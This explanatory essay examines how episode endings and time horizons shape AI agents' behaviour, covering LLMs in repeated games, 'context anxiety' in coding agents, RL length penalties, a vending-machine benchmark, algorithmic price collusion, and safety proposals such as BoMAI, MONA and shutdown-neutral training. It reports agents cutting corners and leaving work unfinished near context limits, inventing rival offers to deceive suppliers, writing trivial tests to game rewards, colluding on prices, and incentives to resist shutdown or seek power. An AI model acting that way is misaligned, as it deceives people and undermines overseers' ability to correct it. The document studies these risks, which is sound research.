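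A very high continuation probability isn't enough to keep cooperation going. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), cooperation between language models eroded even though the announced chance of another round was 99%. At that probability, the expected number of further rounds is always 99, so an approaching end can't be a rational reason for the decline.

### Scoring a model against the right prediction

How much cooperation theory predicts depends on the termination rule. Researchers often describe a model as irrational when it cooperates more than predicted, but it is easy to apply the wrong rule. Pechon-Elkins and Chun, for example, judged models as if they knew the maximum length, which the prompts never stated.

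If a model isn't told the number of rounds, its best choice depends on how many more it expects. Suppose it reaches round 10 against a grim-trigger opponent in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As under random stopping, it should keep cooperating if it expects at least one more round on average. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that round 10 is the last and a 30% chance that the game runs to round 15, it expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 more rounds and should cooperate. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that round 10 is the last, it expects 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 more rounds and should defect.

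Both models see the same prompt and both choose correctly. An experimenter who doesn't know their beliefs can't mark either choice as a mistake. To learn those beliefs, the experimenter can ask a separate copy of the model, at the same point in the game, how many more rounds it expects. Asking the playing copy would be simpler, but the question might change its later choices by drawing attention to the end.

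### Recognised games, round numbers and the guess of ten

Changing the names of the actions doesn't stop a model from recognising the game. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of numerical penalties. Cooperation stayed high, and the models correctly identified the scenario as a prisoner's dilemma when asked about it. The letters in Affonso's prompts, and the A and B that Piche and colleagues used when they trained language models, disguise the game less than this story does.

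Textbooks teach that a finite version of the game leads to defection and an indefinite one makes cooperation possible. A model that recognizes the game could therefore associate "ten rounds" with defection and "may continue" with cooperation without comparing any payoffs. To test for this, an experimenter has to use cases where the association gives the wrong answer, such as an indefinite game with a continuation probability too low to support cooperation.

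The δ = 0 condition of Zheng and colleagues is a case of this kind, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 100% cooperation there suggests association. The model would also cooperate 100% of the time if it preferred cooperating unconditionally, but then it should have cooperated in the fixed one-round game as well. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, which is consistent with correct calculation in the shortest games but shows little response to the horizon in the longer ones.

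A prompt that replaces "10 rounds" with a continuation probability usually changes other features of the prompt too, including its length, the number of references to the future and whether a total appears. Zheng and colleagues warn that minor changes in wording can affect choices unpredictably. Testing several paraphrases of each rule would help, as would a control prompt that mentions a die or a probability that doesn't affect when the game ends.

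Visible round numbers are harmless to a fully rational player when the chance of stopping is constant and known. When the length is fixed but hidden, a model can use them to guess when the game will end. Ten is an obvious guess because many repeated-game experiments last ten rounds, including those of Affonso, Teo, and Buscemi and colleagues. A model that has seen descriptions of such experiments might start to defect around round 10 without being told the length.

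None of these studies tests for this directly, but an experimenter could do so by hiding the length, running 15-round games against a program that always retaliates, and checking whether cooperation dips at round 10. In a second set of games, the prompt could number the rounds from 4 instead of 1. If the dip moves to the seventh round played, now numbered 10, the model is reacting to the displayed number. If it stays at the tenth round played, the model is probably counting the entries in its history. A third set without round numbers would show whether removing them prevents the dip.

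Results for one model may not carry over to its successor, so these tests need repeating with each release. Across all of Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. These changes between generations were larger than most of the effects experimenters have produced by changing the stated horizon.

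## Language-model agents in use: context limits, budgets and simulated businesses

Language models also reach the end of an episode outside games, when they work as agents that write code or run a business by calling software tools over many steps. They usually have no partner to defect on, so an endgame effect is more likely to appear as rushed or unfinished work. The most common ending comes from the limit of the context window, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can handle at once. The model's instructions, its earlier steps and whatever its tools return all count toward this limit.

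### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

The best-known case comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes moving the company's coding agent, Devin, to a then-new Anthropic model. As the context window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the limit, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

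Telling the model at the start of the prompt to keep going wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end. The model also went back to behaving normally when Cognition switched on a context window of 1 million tokens, then a beta feature, but capped use at 200,000.

This is probably because Anthropic's software gives the model information about how much room it has. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, some models receive the size of the window at the start and a count of the remaining tokens after each tool call. After 190,000 tokens, the count would be 10,000 for a model with a 200,000-token window and 810,000 for one with a 1-million-token window, though both would have the same amount of text to process. If the beta feature changed nothing else, the shortcuts were therefore a response to the stated limit and can't have come only from the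 loss of accuracy that Anthropic says occurs as the window fills.

Cognition also observed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong figures. This is puzzling because the countdown should have supplied the right ones. The model may have been estimating between updates, but Cognition gives no examples that would settle this.

This account comes from the developer, Cognition, which has not published measurements of the effect. Cognition reports an 18% improvement in planning and 12% in overall test scores, but those figures compare the new Devin with the old one. They don't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much the larger window helped. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, repeated the account in Fortune without adding an independent test.

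### What Anthropic reported about later models

Anthropic had introduced the countdown as a benefit, claiming in *What's new in Claude 4.5* that it "helps prevent premature task abandonment", the opposite of what Cognition saw. By October 2025, Anthropic was also warning developers in its prompting guide that Claude might wrap up work as it approached the limit.

Anthropic's engineers also found that agents tended to wrap up early when building complete applications over several hours. They compare two ways of continuing past the context limit. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A reset clears the context window and starts a new agent with notes from the previous one. Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early after compaction, so the engineers used resets, which added cost and delay. The tendency largely disappeared with Claude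 Opus 4.5, and they went back to one continuous session with compaction.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says more strongly that with Opus 4.5 "the behavior was gone" and the resets no longer served a purpose. Neither account gives figures. Opus 4.5 was also more capable in general, so it's unclear which change in training or design caused the improvement.

Most of Anthropic's newest models (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, the Fable models, and Opus models from 4.7 onwards) don't receive the automatic countdown, though Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 do. Anthropic doesn't say in the documentation whether early stopping was the reason.

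Removing the countdown may not prevent all early stopping. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. It doesn't give a cause there, but the cause can't be an automatic countdown because Haiku 5.5 doesn't receive one.

### How training could teach a model to stop early

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is often a single response, which ends when the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's policy therefore affects how long the episode lasts. A longer response leaves more room for reasoning and checking, but it takes more computation and can accumulate errors.

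Their survey describes several ways to control length. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit, and lowers the limit during training. DAPO applies a penalty that grows as a response runs further over the limit. LCPO states a token budget in the prompt and combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on length. A designer can also leave truncated answers out of the update, so that they don't change the probability of anything the model did.

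These choices can reward very different behavior. Suppose responses are limited to 8,000 tokens and a model can solve a problem in two ways. A shortcut takes 3,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. A careful method finishes in 7,000 tokens half the time, with 90% of those answers right, and hits the limit the other half. The table shows the average score for each method.

| What happens at the limit | Shortcut | Careful method |
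|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Zero reward, with a penalty rising from 0 at 6,000 tokens to 1 at 8,000 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Truncated answers left out | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Estimated value of the unfinished answer | 0.60 | 0.90 |

(The last row assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the unfinished answers would also have been right 90% of the time.)

The first two rows treat the limit as part of the task, so the shortcut scores higher. Stating a budget in the prompt and penalising overruns also makes the limit part of the task, but it lets the model learn different habits for different budgets. The model could learn to take the shortcut when given 8,000 tokens and to use the careful method when given 20,000, provided the careful method always finishes within that budget.

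Leaving out truncated answers and estimating their value both treat the limit as a convenience of training. Single-agent researchers use the second approach, called bootstrapping, to handle truncation. Leaving answers out discards information. A method that hits the limit 99 times in 100 would still look excellent if its one finished answer were right, so training would do little to make the model finish. Bootstrapping avoids this problem if the estimates are good, but Yang and colleagues found that language-model researchers have hardly explored it.

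Discounting could also shorten responses without a fixed length limit. Most language-model training uses γ = 1, so a correct final answer earns the same reward however long it takes. With γ = 0.9999 per token, a reward of 1 would be worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. Yang and colleagues note that this use of the discount factor is also largely unexplored.

An agent trained under a hard token limit can also learn to stop well before reaching it. Suppose that finishing now would earn 0.7, while continuing would earn 0.9, or nothing if the agent runs out of tokens first. Continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of running out is below about 22%. An agent often can't estimate this chance well, because a tool may return a few words or thousands. An agent that learned to stop early in training might still do so later, even when the developer's software would have let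 it continue.

This would explain what Cognition saw, but the observation doesn't establish the cause. Cognition suspected that training was the reason, partly because Sonnet 4.5 ran many tools in parallel early on and became more cautious near the limit. The model could instead have picked up habits from human writing about deadlines. The countdown's wording may also matter, because Anthropic's software labels each update a "system warning", even when 165,000 of 200,000 tokens remain.

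A developer could separate some of these explanations by copying a coding session at 150,000 tokens and changing only the message about how many tokens remain. Some copies would be told 50,000, some 850,000, and others would be given no number. Another group could be given the same numbers without the word "warning". Comparing how many copies in each group finish the task would show how the message affects behaviour. To find out where the habit came from, the developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different treatments of the limit.

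### Budgets that are meant to change behaviour

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional feature for developers who want an agent to change what it does as its tokens run out. The developer sets a token total for everything the agent does in response to a request, including its reasoning and the results its tools return. The model sees a running countdown, which it can use to prioritise its work and report its findings before the budget is gone. Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and recent Opus models support the feature, so developers using them can choose whether to show the agent a limit.

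The budget is advisory, and the agent may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting strictly limits the output of each request, so a response can be cut off even when the agent is within its task budget.

A stated budget needs to be realistic. Anthropic recommends first running typical tasks without a budget, then starting with one large enough to cover 99% of them. It also warns that the model reasons less as the budget runs down. Less reasoning is useful if the developer wants to save money, but it could produce the same rushed work that Cognition was trying to prevent.

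The countdown can also be misleading. A new user request is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the count currently still includes earlier conversation that remains in the window, so an agent answering a follow-up question could see much less than its full budget. The agent can also see more budget than it has if a developer's own software shortens the conversation without passing on the number of tokens already used, because the countdown then leaves out the removed tokens.

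### Unsold stock in a simulated business

A time limit can distort decisions even when the agent has plenty of tokens. Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine and scores it by how much money it has after 365 simulated days. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate what it pays, and set prices that suit its customers, as Andon Labs co-founder Petersson explains in *Vending-Bench* (2026).

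Whether an agent has a reason to stop buying stock near the end depends on how the score treats unsold stock. If only cash counts, an item bought for $1 and still unsold on day 365 lowers the score by $1. If the score values stock at cost, the same item leaves it unchanged. If the item would sell for $2 with probability p before the end, buying it changes the expected score by 2p − 1 dollars under the cash rule, which is a gain only if p is above one half. With stock valued at cost, the change is 2p + (1 − p) − 1 = p dollars, so buying never lowers the expected score.

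Suppose an agent has an empty vending machine and six days left. Customers buy ten items a day at $2 each, and the agent can place one last order at $1 an item. The order arrives immediately, and there are no other costs.

| Items ordered | Change in score, cash only | Change in score, stock at cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +$60 | +$60 |
| 100 | +$20 | +$60 |
| 1,000 | −$880 | +$60 |

If the score counts only cash, the agent should order exactly what it can sell by the end. It should also cut prices on the last day if that would clear leftover stock, since ten cents for an item is better than nothing. This makes sense for a business that is closing, but one that will continue should not sell an item for ten cents if replacing it the next morning would cost $1.

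Valuing stock at cost removes the pressure to sell everything, but it also removes the penalty for buying 1,000 items that would take 100 days to sell. A designer could instead count only the stock likely to sell in the next 30 days, valued at cost. At ten sales a day, that is 300 items, so the 1,000-item order would lower the score by $580, while the 100-item order would still raise it by $60.

This calculation shows what the scoring rule rewards, not what models do. Petersson describes agents inventing rival offers to get a better price from suppliers, but that would save money on any day of the year, so it isn't evidence of an endgame effect. In another case, Claude Fable considered withholding a refund, reasoning that the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. This isn't evidence of one either, because the reason it gave had nothing to do with the closing date.

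Agents can also neglect the future when no end is approaching. Andon Labs gave agents real radio stations to run as businesses, and Petersson reports that they spent money almost as soon as it came in, partly on new songs, and showed little sign of investing for the long term. If an agent in Vending-Bench 2 made no investments in December, a designer would need to check whether it had made any in June before concluding that the approaching end of the run was the cause.

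Andon Labs has a method that copies the history of a working business and runs many simulated continuations from that point. Petersson used it to repeat a harmful song request 25 times for each model. To test for a real ending effect, researchers could copy a vending business on day 350, then tell half the copies that the business will close on day 365 and the other half that it will continue. If only the first group ran down its stock, the announced closing date would be the likely cause.

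### Concealing the limit, stating it, or valuing what is left

Hiding a limit makes most sense when reaching it does no harm. An agent has little use for a countdown if the developer's software will save its work and carry on. But if the run ends at the limit, an agent that can't see it may run out of tokens halfway through editing a file. Cognition went further than hiding the limit and gave the model a false impression of how much room it had. That can work if the software takes over at 200,000 tokens, but not if the agent has to submit its finished work by then.

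An accurate statement avoids this risk, but it should cover what happens at the limit as well as where the limit is. Anthropic's suggested prompt accurately tells the model that compaction will let it continue from where it left off, and instructs it to save its progress and not stop early. Such a prompt may still not overcome a strong habit. Cognition had to repeat its instructions, and Anthropic's engineers still needed resets with Sonnet 4.5 even though compaction would have let the work continue.

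Giving an agent credit for what remains at the end of an episode addresses the incentive directly, and in training it changes what the algorithm optimises. A coding agent that runs out of tokens could be scored on how well a fresh agent finishes the job from its files and notes. This would reward preparing a useful handoff instead of rushing to make the work look finished. It would also expose notes that leave out important details of the task, as Cognition found Sonnet 4.5's sometimes did. If the score also deducted points for token use, it would discourage the model from using more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, which Cognition sometimes saw it do.

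It is hard to choose a value that the agent can't inflate. Counting passed tests, for instance, could lead a coding agent to do the easy parts first and leave the central problem untouched. Similarly, if stock is valued at cost, a vending agent can fill its storeroom with things nobody will buy.

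## Side effects: collusion, longer planning and missed deadlines

Stopping episodes at random, training without episodes and valuing what an agent leaves behind all give the agent a reason to invest in the future from the first step. Designers want some of these investments, such as keeping a partner's trust, but the same incentive can also encourage investments they don't want.

### Collusion between pricing algorithms

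Two rival sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. The customers who pay the high prices aren't players in the game. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning algorithms set prices in a market with no last period. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and saw only the previous period's prices. A session stopped once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, but the algorithms always counted future profit, so they had no final period to exploit.

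Across a wide range of learning settings, the algorithms' profits averaged between 70% and 90% on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what the two sellers would earn if a single monopolist set both prices. If one algorithm cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

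The threshold formula from the prisoner's dilemma, (T − R)/(T − P), applies here too. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 33.75 a period if both charge the monopoly price and 22.29 if they compete. A seller who undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price earns about 41.2. A grim trigger can therefore sustain monopoly prices only if the weight on the next period is at least (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

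Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering the discount factor γ. The profit gain fell smoothly, from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one would by itself produce a gain of about 12%, so most of that 16% may not be collusion. Lowering γ further raised the gain slightly, which the theory doesn't predict. They think this happened because γ also affects how fast the algorithm replaces old estimates with new ones.

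High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that a long horizon is at work. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) repeats the distinction between genuine collusion, which is sustained by rewards and punishments, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which algorithms restricted output, and so kept prices high, even though they had no memory and gave no weight to future rewards. These algorithms could not punish a rival or benefit from avoiding punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning with enough random exploration didn't collude.

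### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market. Each run lasted 300 periods, but the prompt didn't mention a last period. They told the model to maximise long-run profit and gave it the results of up to 100 previous periods, along with its own notes. The length was fixed and hidden, but the model couldn't have learned it, because each run started afresh and nobody trained it on the results.

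The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level of 1.47. One version of the prompt reminded them that a lower price usually sells more, but their prices still averaged 1.689, about halfway to the monopoly price of 1.92. Another version, which repeated the emphasis on profit, led to even higher prices. When Fish and colleagues tested this version on GPT-5.2 in 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

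To test the effect of patience, they also changed the first prompt to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", and ran it 12 times. The average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as before. The models' plans mentioned price wars more often under this prompt, so talk of discounting the future may have drawn attention to it.

However, this is a mild test of the horizon. A seller who weights next period's profit at 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.39, also prefers to have it sooner. The goal in the prompt was still profit over many periods, so even a perfectly rational seller could have kept colluding.

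In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the horizon more sharply. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and gave some agents a long horizon and others a short one. Two long-horizon agents set prices 22% above the competitive level, a mixed pair set them 10% above it, and two short-horizon agents priced competitively. A large enough difference in the stated horizon can therefore change a model's prices. The result also suggests that one short-horizon seller is enough to weaken collusion.

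A visible end reduces collusion without necessarily preventing it. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) trained two agents to sell a limited stock, such as airline seats, over exactly 20 steps. Backward induction predicts competitive prices throughout, but agents trained with deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates, raised their prices together and then both undercut near the end. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), DQN agents averaged 0.23 in training and PPO agents 0.43. Longer episodes tended to produce more collusion, because they left more time for punishment.

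Friedrich and colleagues report that limiting the agents' view of the time didn't significantly hinder collusion. This makes sense because hiding the end would, if anything, remove an obstacle to collusion, and an agent that can still see its own stock running down can use that to tell the time.

### Safety proposals that rely on a short horizon

Some safety researchers want the agent to count reward only over a short, finite period. An agent that counts reward far into the future can gain by acquiring money, access or influence now and using them later. If reward stops at the end of a short episode, anything the agent could gain afterwards is worth nothing to it.

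Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter built a theoretical agent around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their boxed myopic agent, or BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Gaining power in the outside world would not earn the agent more reward in that episode, because it can't affect anything outside until the door opens. They contrast BoMAI with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward without such a boundary and would eventually seek power to control its own rewards.

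"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit, given its assumptions, but offers only informal arguments about how it behaves before then. It also calls the design impractical. The proposal still shows why the treatment of the cutoff matters. Suppose that on the last step, an agent can give up 1 point for access that would earn 0.1 points on every step after the door opens. If the end is a true termination, the agent loses 1 point. With partial-episode bootstrapping and γ = 0.99, the later rewards are worth 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9 points, so getting access gains a net 8.9. Bootstrapping, the correction that stops a robot from diving at the finish, would therefore remove the protection BoMAI depends on, which is that rewards after the episode don't count.

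*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, reduces the horizon to a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the steps the overseer expects to help.

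In one of the three MONA test settings, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose that thorough tests earn 0.9 on the first step and lead to an average of 0.5 on the second, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and lead to 1.0. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.8 for trivial tests and 1.4 for thorough ones. MONA counts only the first step's reward when training the model to write tests, so it favours thorough ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced high measured rewards but code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better code, with lower measured rewards.

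MONA's protection comes from what training optimises. It hides nothing from the agent, which may know exactly how many steps remain. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn to cheat over several steps, because the reward once more contained information about the future. The method also can't stop cheating within a single step, and it may prevent the agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

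### How incentives can cross the boundary

A short horizon in the learning algorithm doesn't guarantee a short horizon in the whole training process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
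|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but a full point less on the next step. The agents trained with γ = 0, so they should have ignored the next step and defected. With a basic learning algorithm, they almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Replacing the low scorers therefore spread cooperation, even though each agent's own updates favoured defection. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating.

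Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail without any selection step. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It didn't observe its previous action, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so a different agent benefits from its choices. This largely solved the problem in the small tests. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system change its users' interests more.

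The boundary in these experiments was a single step, but the same thing could happen between episodes. Suppose a coding agent can leave scripts in a folder that survives the reset, and its learning algorithm gives it no credit for helping the next episode. If the developer keeps whichever version scores best over a hundred episodes, they will still tend to select versions that leave useful scripts behind. Clearing the folder at each reset would remove that advantage.

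Even a perfect episode boundary in training doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. Suppose an agent is trained to collect coins in 100-step episodes. If nothing it does can affect what happens after step 100, the goals "collect coins before step 100" and "collect coins" lead to the same actions, so training can't distinguish between them. If the agent can give up coins now for more coins after the episode, training penalises the second goal, but only to the extent that acting on it reduces the coins collected during the episode. An agent that understood this could also avoid the penalty by waiting until training was over to make such trades.

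MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides for cheating over several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee the agent won't cheat this way. A model may have acquired a character that leads it to do so for other reasons. A language model, for example, could acquire one from the human writing it learns from before any reinforcement learning. BoMAI avoids this problem because it's defined as a planner that maximises the reward of its current episode, but a trained neural network can't be assumed to do this. A bounded episode is still useful because it doesn't reinforce plans whose rewards come only after it ends, but tests are also needed to see what the agent does when such a plan is available.

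### Neutrality about when the episode ends

An agent that earns reward on every step usually has a reason to make the episode longer. Random stopping doesn't remove this reason. If an agent earns 3 points a round and δ is 0.9, it expects another 27 points after the current round. Raising δ to 0.95 increases this to 57, so an action that does so is worth up to 30 points. If the episode ends when a person switches the agent off, the agent has a reason to resist.

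Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to remove this reason through training. They want agents to have preferences between courses of action of the same length but not between courses of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent that always picks X over Y prefers X, and an agent that picks at random between them has no preference.

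Their reward scheme groups short runs, called mini-episodes, into a longer series. The agent earns reward for doing its task in each mini-episode, but the more often it has already chosen a particular length in the series, the less it earns for choosing that length again. The agent can't tell which mini-episode it's in, so it can't just alternate between lengths.

Suppose that a series has two mini-episodes, that the best route of either length earns 1 point, and that repeating a length multiplies the second reward by 0.9. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9. One that chooses each length half the time repeats a length in only half of all series, so it earns 1.95 on average, the most it can get, if it also follows the best route for whichever length it chooses.

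They tested the scheme on small grids with coins to collect. In their main example, a mini-episode lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in the short version and 3 in the long one, so an ordinary agent should always press the button. The intended agent presses it half the time, taking the 3-point coin when it does and the 2-point coin when it doesn't.

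They scored agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with the new scheme became useful and neutral in this grid and eight others, and needed few extra mini-episodes to learn to collect coins effectively.

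A neutral agent can know exactly when the episode will end and still give up nothing to change that. Thornley and colleagues list a separate proposal, which is to keep the agent unaware that shutdown is possible. Such an agent may still want more time, and would try to get it if it discovered how.

Making an agent neutral about the length of a game doesn't prevent endgame effects either. Such an agent, if otherwise selfish, would still defect in the last round if it knew which round was last, because defecting then doesn't change the game's length.

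The coin-collecting gridworlds also don't test the hardest step in the argument. Their agents chose between lengths that were certain. A more capable agent would usually choose between actions that make shutdown more or less likely, and picking at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be unacceptable. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent without preferences between lengths would plausibly never spend resources to shift those odds. This is a philosophical argument about how the trained behaviour would extend to uncertain lengths.

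### Meeting a deadline for the first time

Concealing the end in training also gives an agent no chance to learn how to handle deadlines, which many real tasks have. If a designer includes an input for the time remaining but sets it to "unknown" in every training episode, training never corrects the agent's response to "three steps left". The agent might ignore the number or do something strange.

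An agent that ignores how much time is left can miss deadlines. Pardo and colleagues' bootstrapped agent, for example, would set off for a distant goal that it had no time to reach. Baker's agents still reciprocated on the last step of a game, but they didn't know it was the last, so his test doesn't show how they would have reacted to a countdown.

Language models are less likely to ignore a deadline, because their training text mentions so many. The danger is that they come with habits the designer never chose, such as the rushed work Cognition saw from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

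Designers could mix the two kinds of training. In some episodes the agent sees a countdown, and the algorithm treats the end as a true termination. In others the countdown input reads "unknown", and the designer uses random stopping or bootstraps at the cutoff. The agent needs this input to tell the two cases apart. This may teach the agent to finish on time when it has a deadline and to behave as if the future continues when it doesn't.

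The support for this is indirect. Time-aware agents and language models trained on stated token budgets can learn to adjust to a limit, but neither result shows that an agent can learn endgame behaviour in one kind of episode without carrying it into the other. Dal Bó's students did carry their behaviour over from one-shot games.

A designer could also start every episode without a visible end and announce a countdown partway through, as when a manager sets a deadline for work already under way. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that after each round there is a 10% chance that a countdown of five final rounds begins. Selfish players would defect throughout the countdown. But they would do so whatever had happened earlier, so those five rounds don't affect their choices before the announcement. Until then, players can always expect an average of nine more rounds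 before the countdown, and an average of one is enough to deter defection. Cooperation can therefore survive until the announcement, as long as nobody can predict when it will come.

Both players may defect for up to five rounds, and each would then score up to 10 points less than with full cooperation. Shorter notice would reduce this loss but leave less time to finish work in progress. For example, a robot that needs five steps to put down what it is carrying needs at least five steps' notice.

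The designer should test whether mixed training has worked by using deadlines the agent hasn't seen. An agent that trained on countdowns of 5 to 50 steps could face one of 100, a countdown that starts late, or a deadline that moves. The designer should also compare the agent with one that never trained on countdowns, using episodes with no stated end. If the agent that trained on countdowns defects earlier or leaves more work unfinished, that training has changed how it behaves even when no deadline is given.
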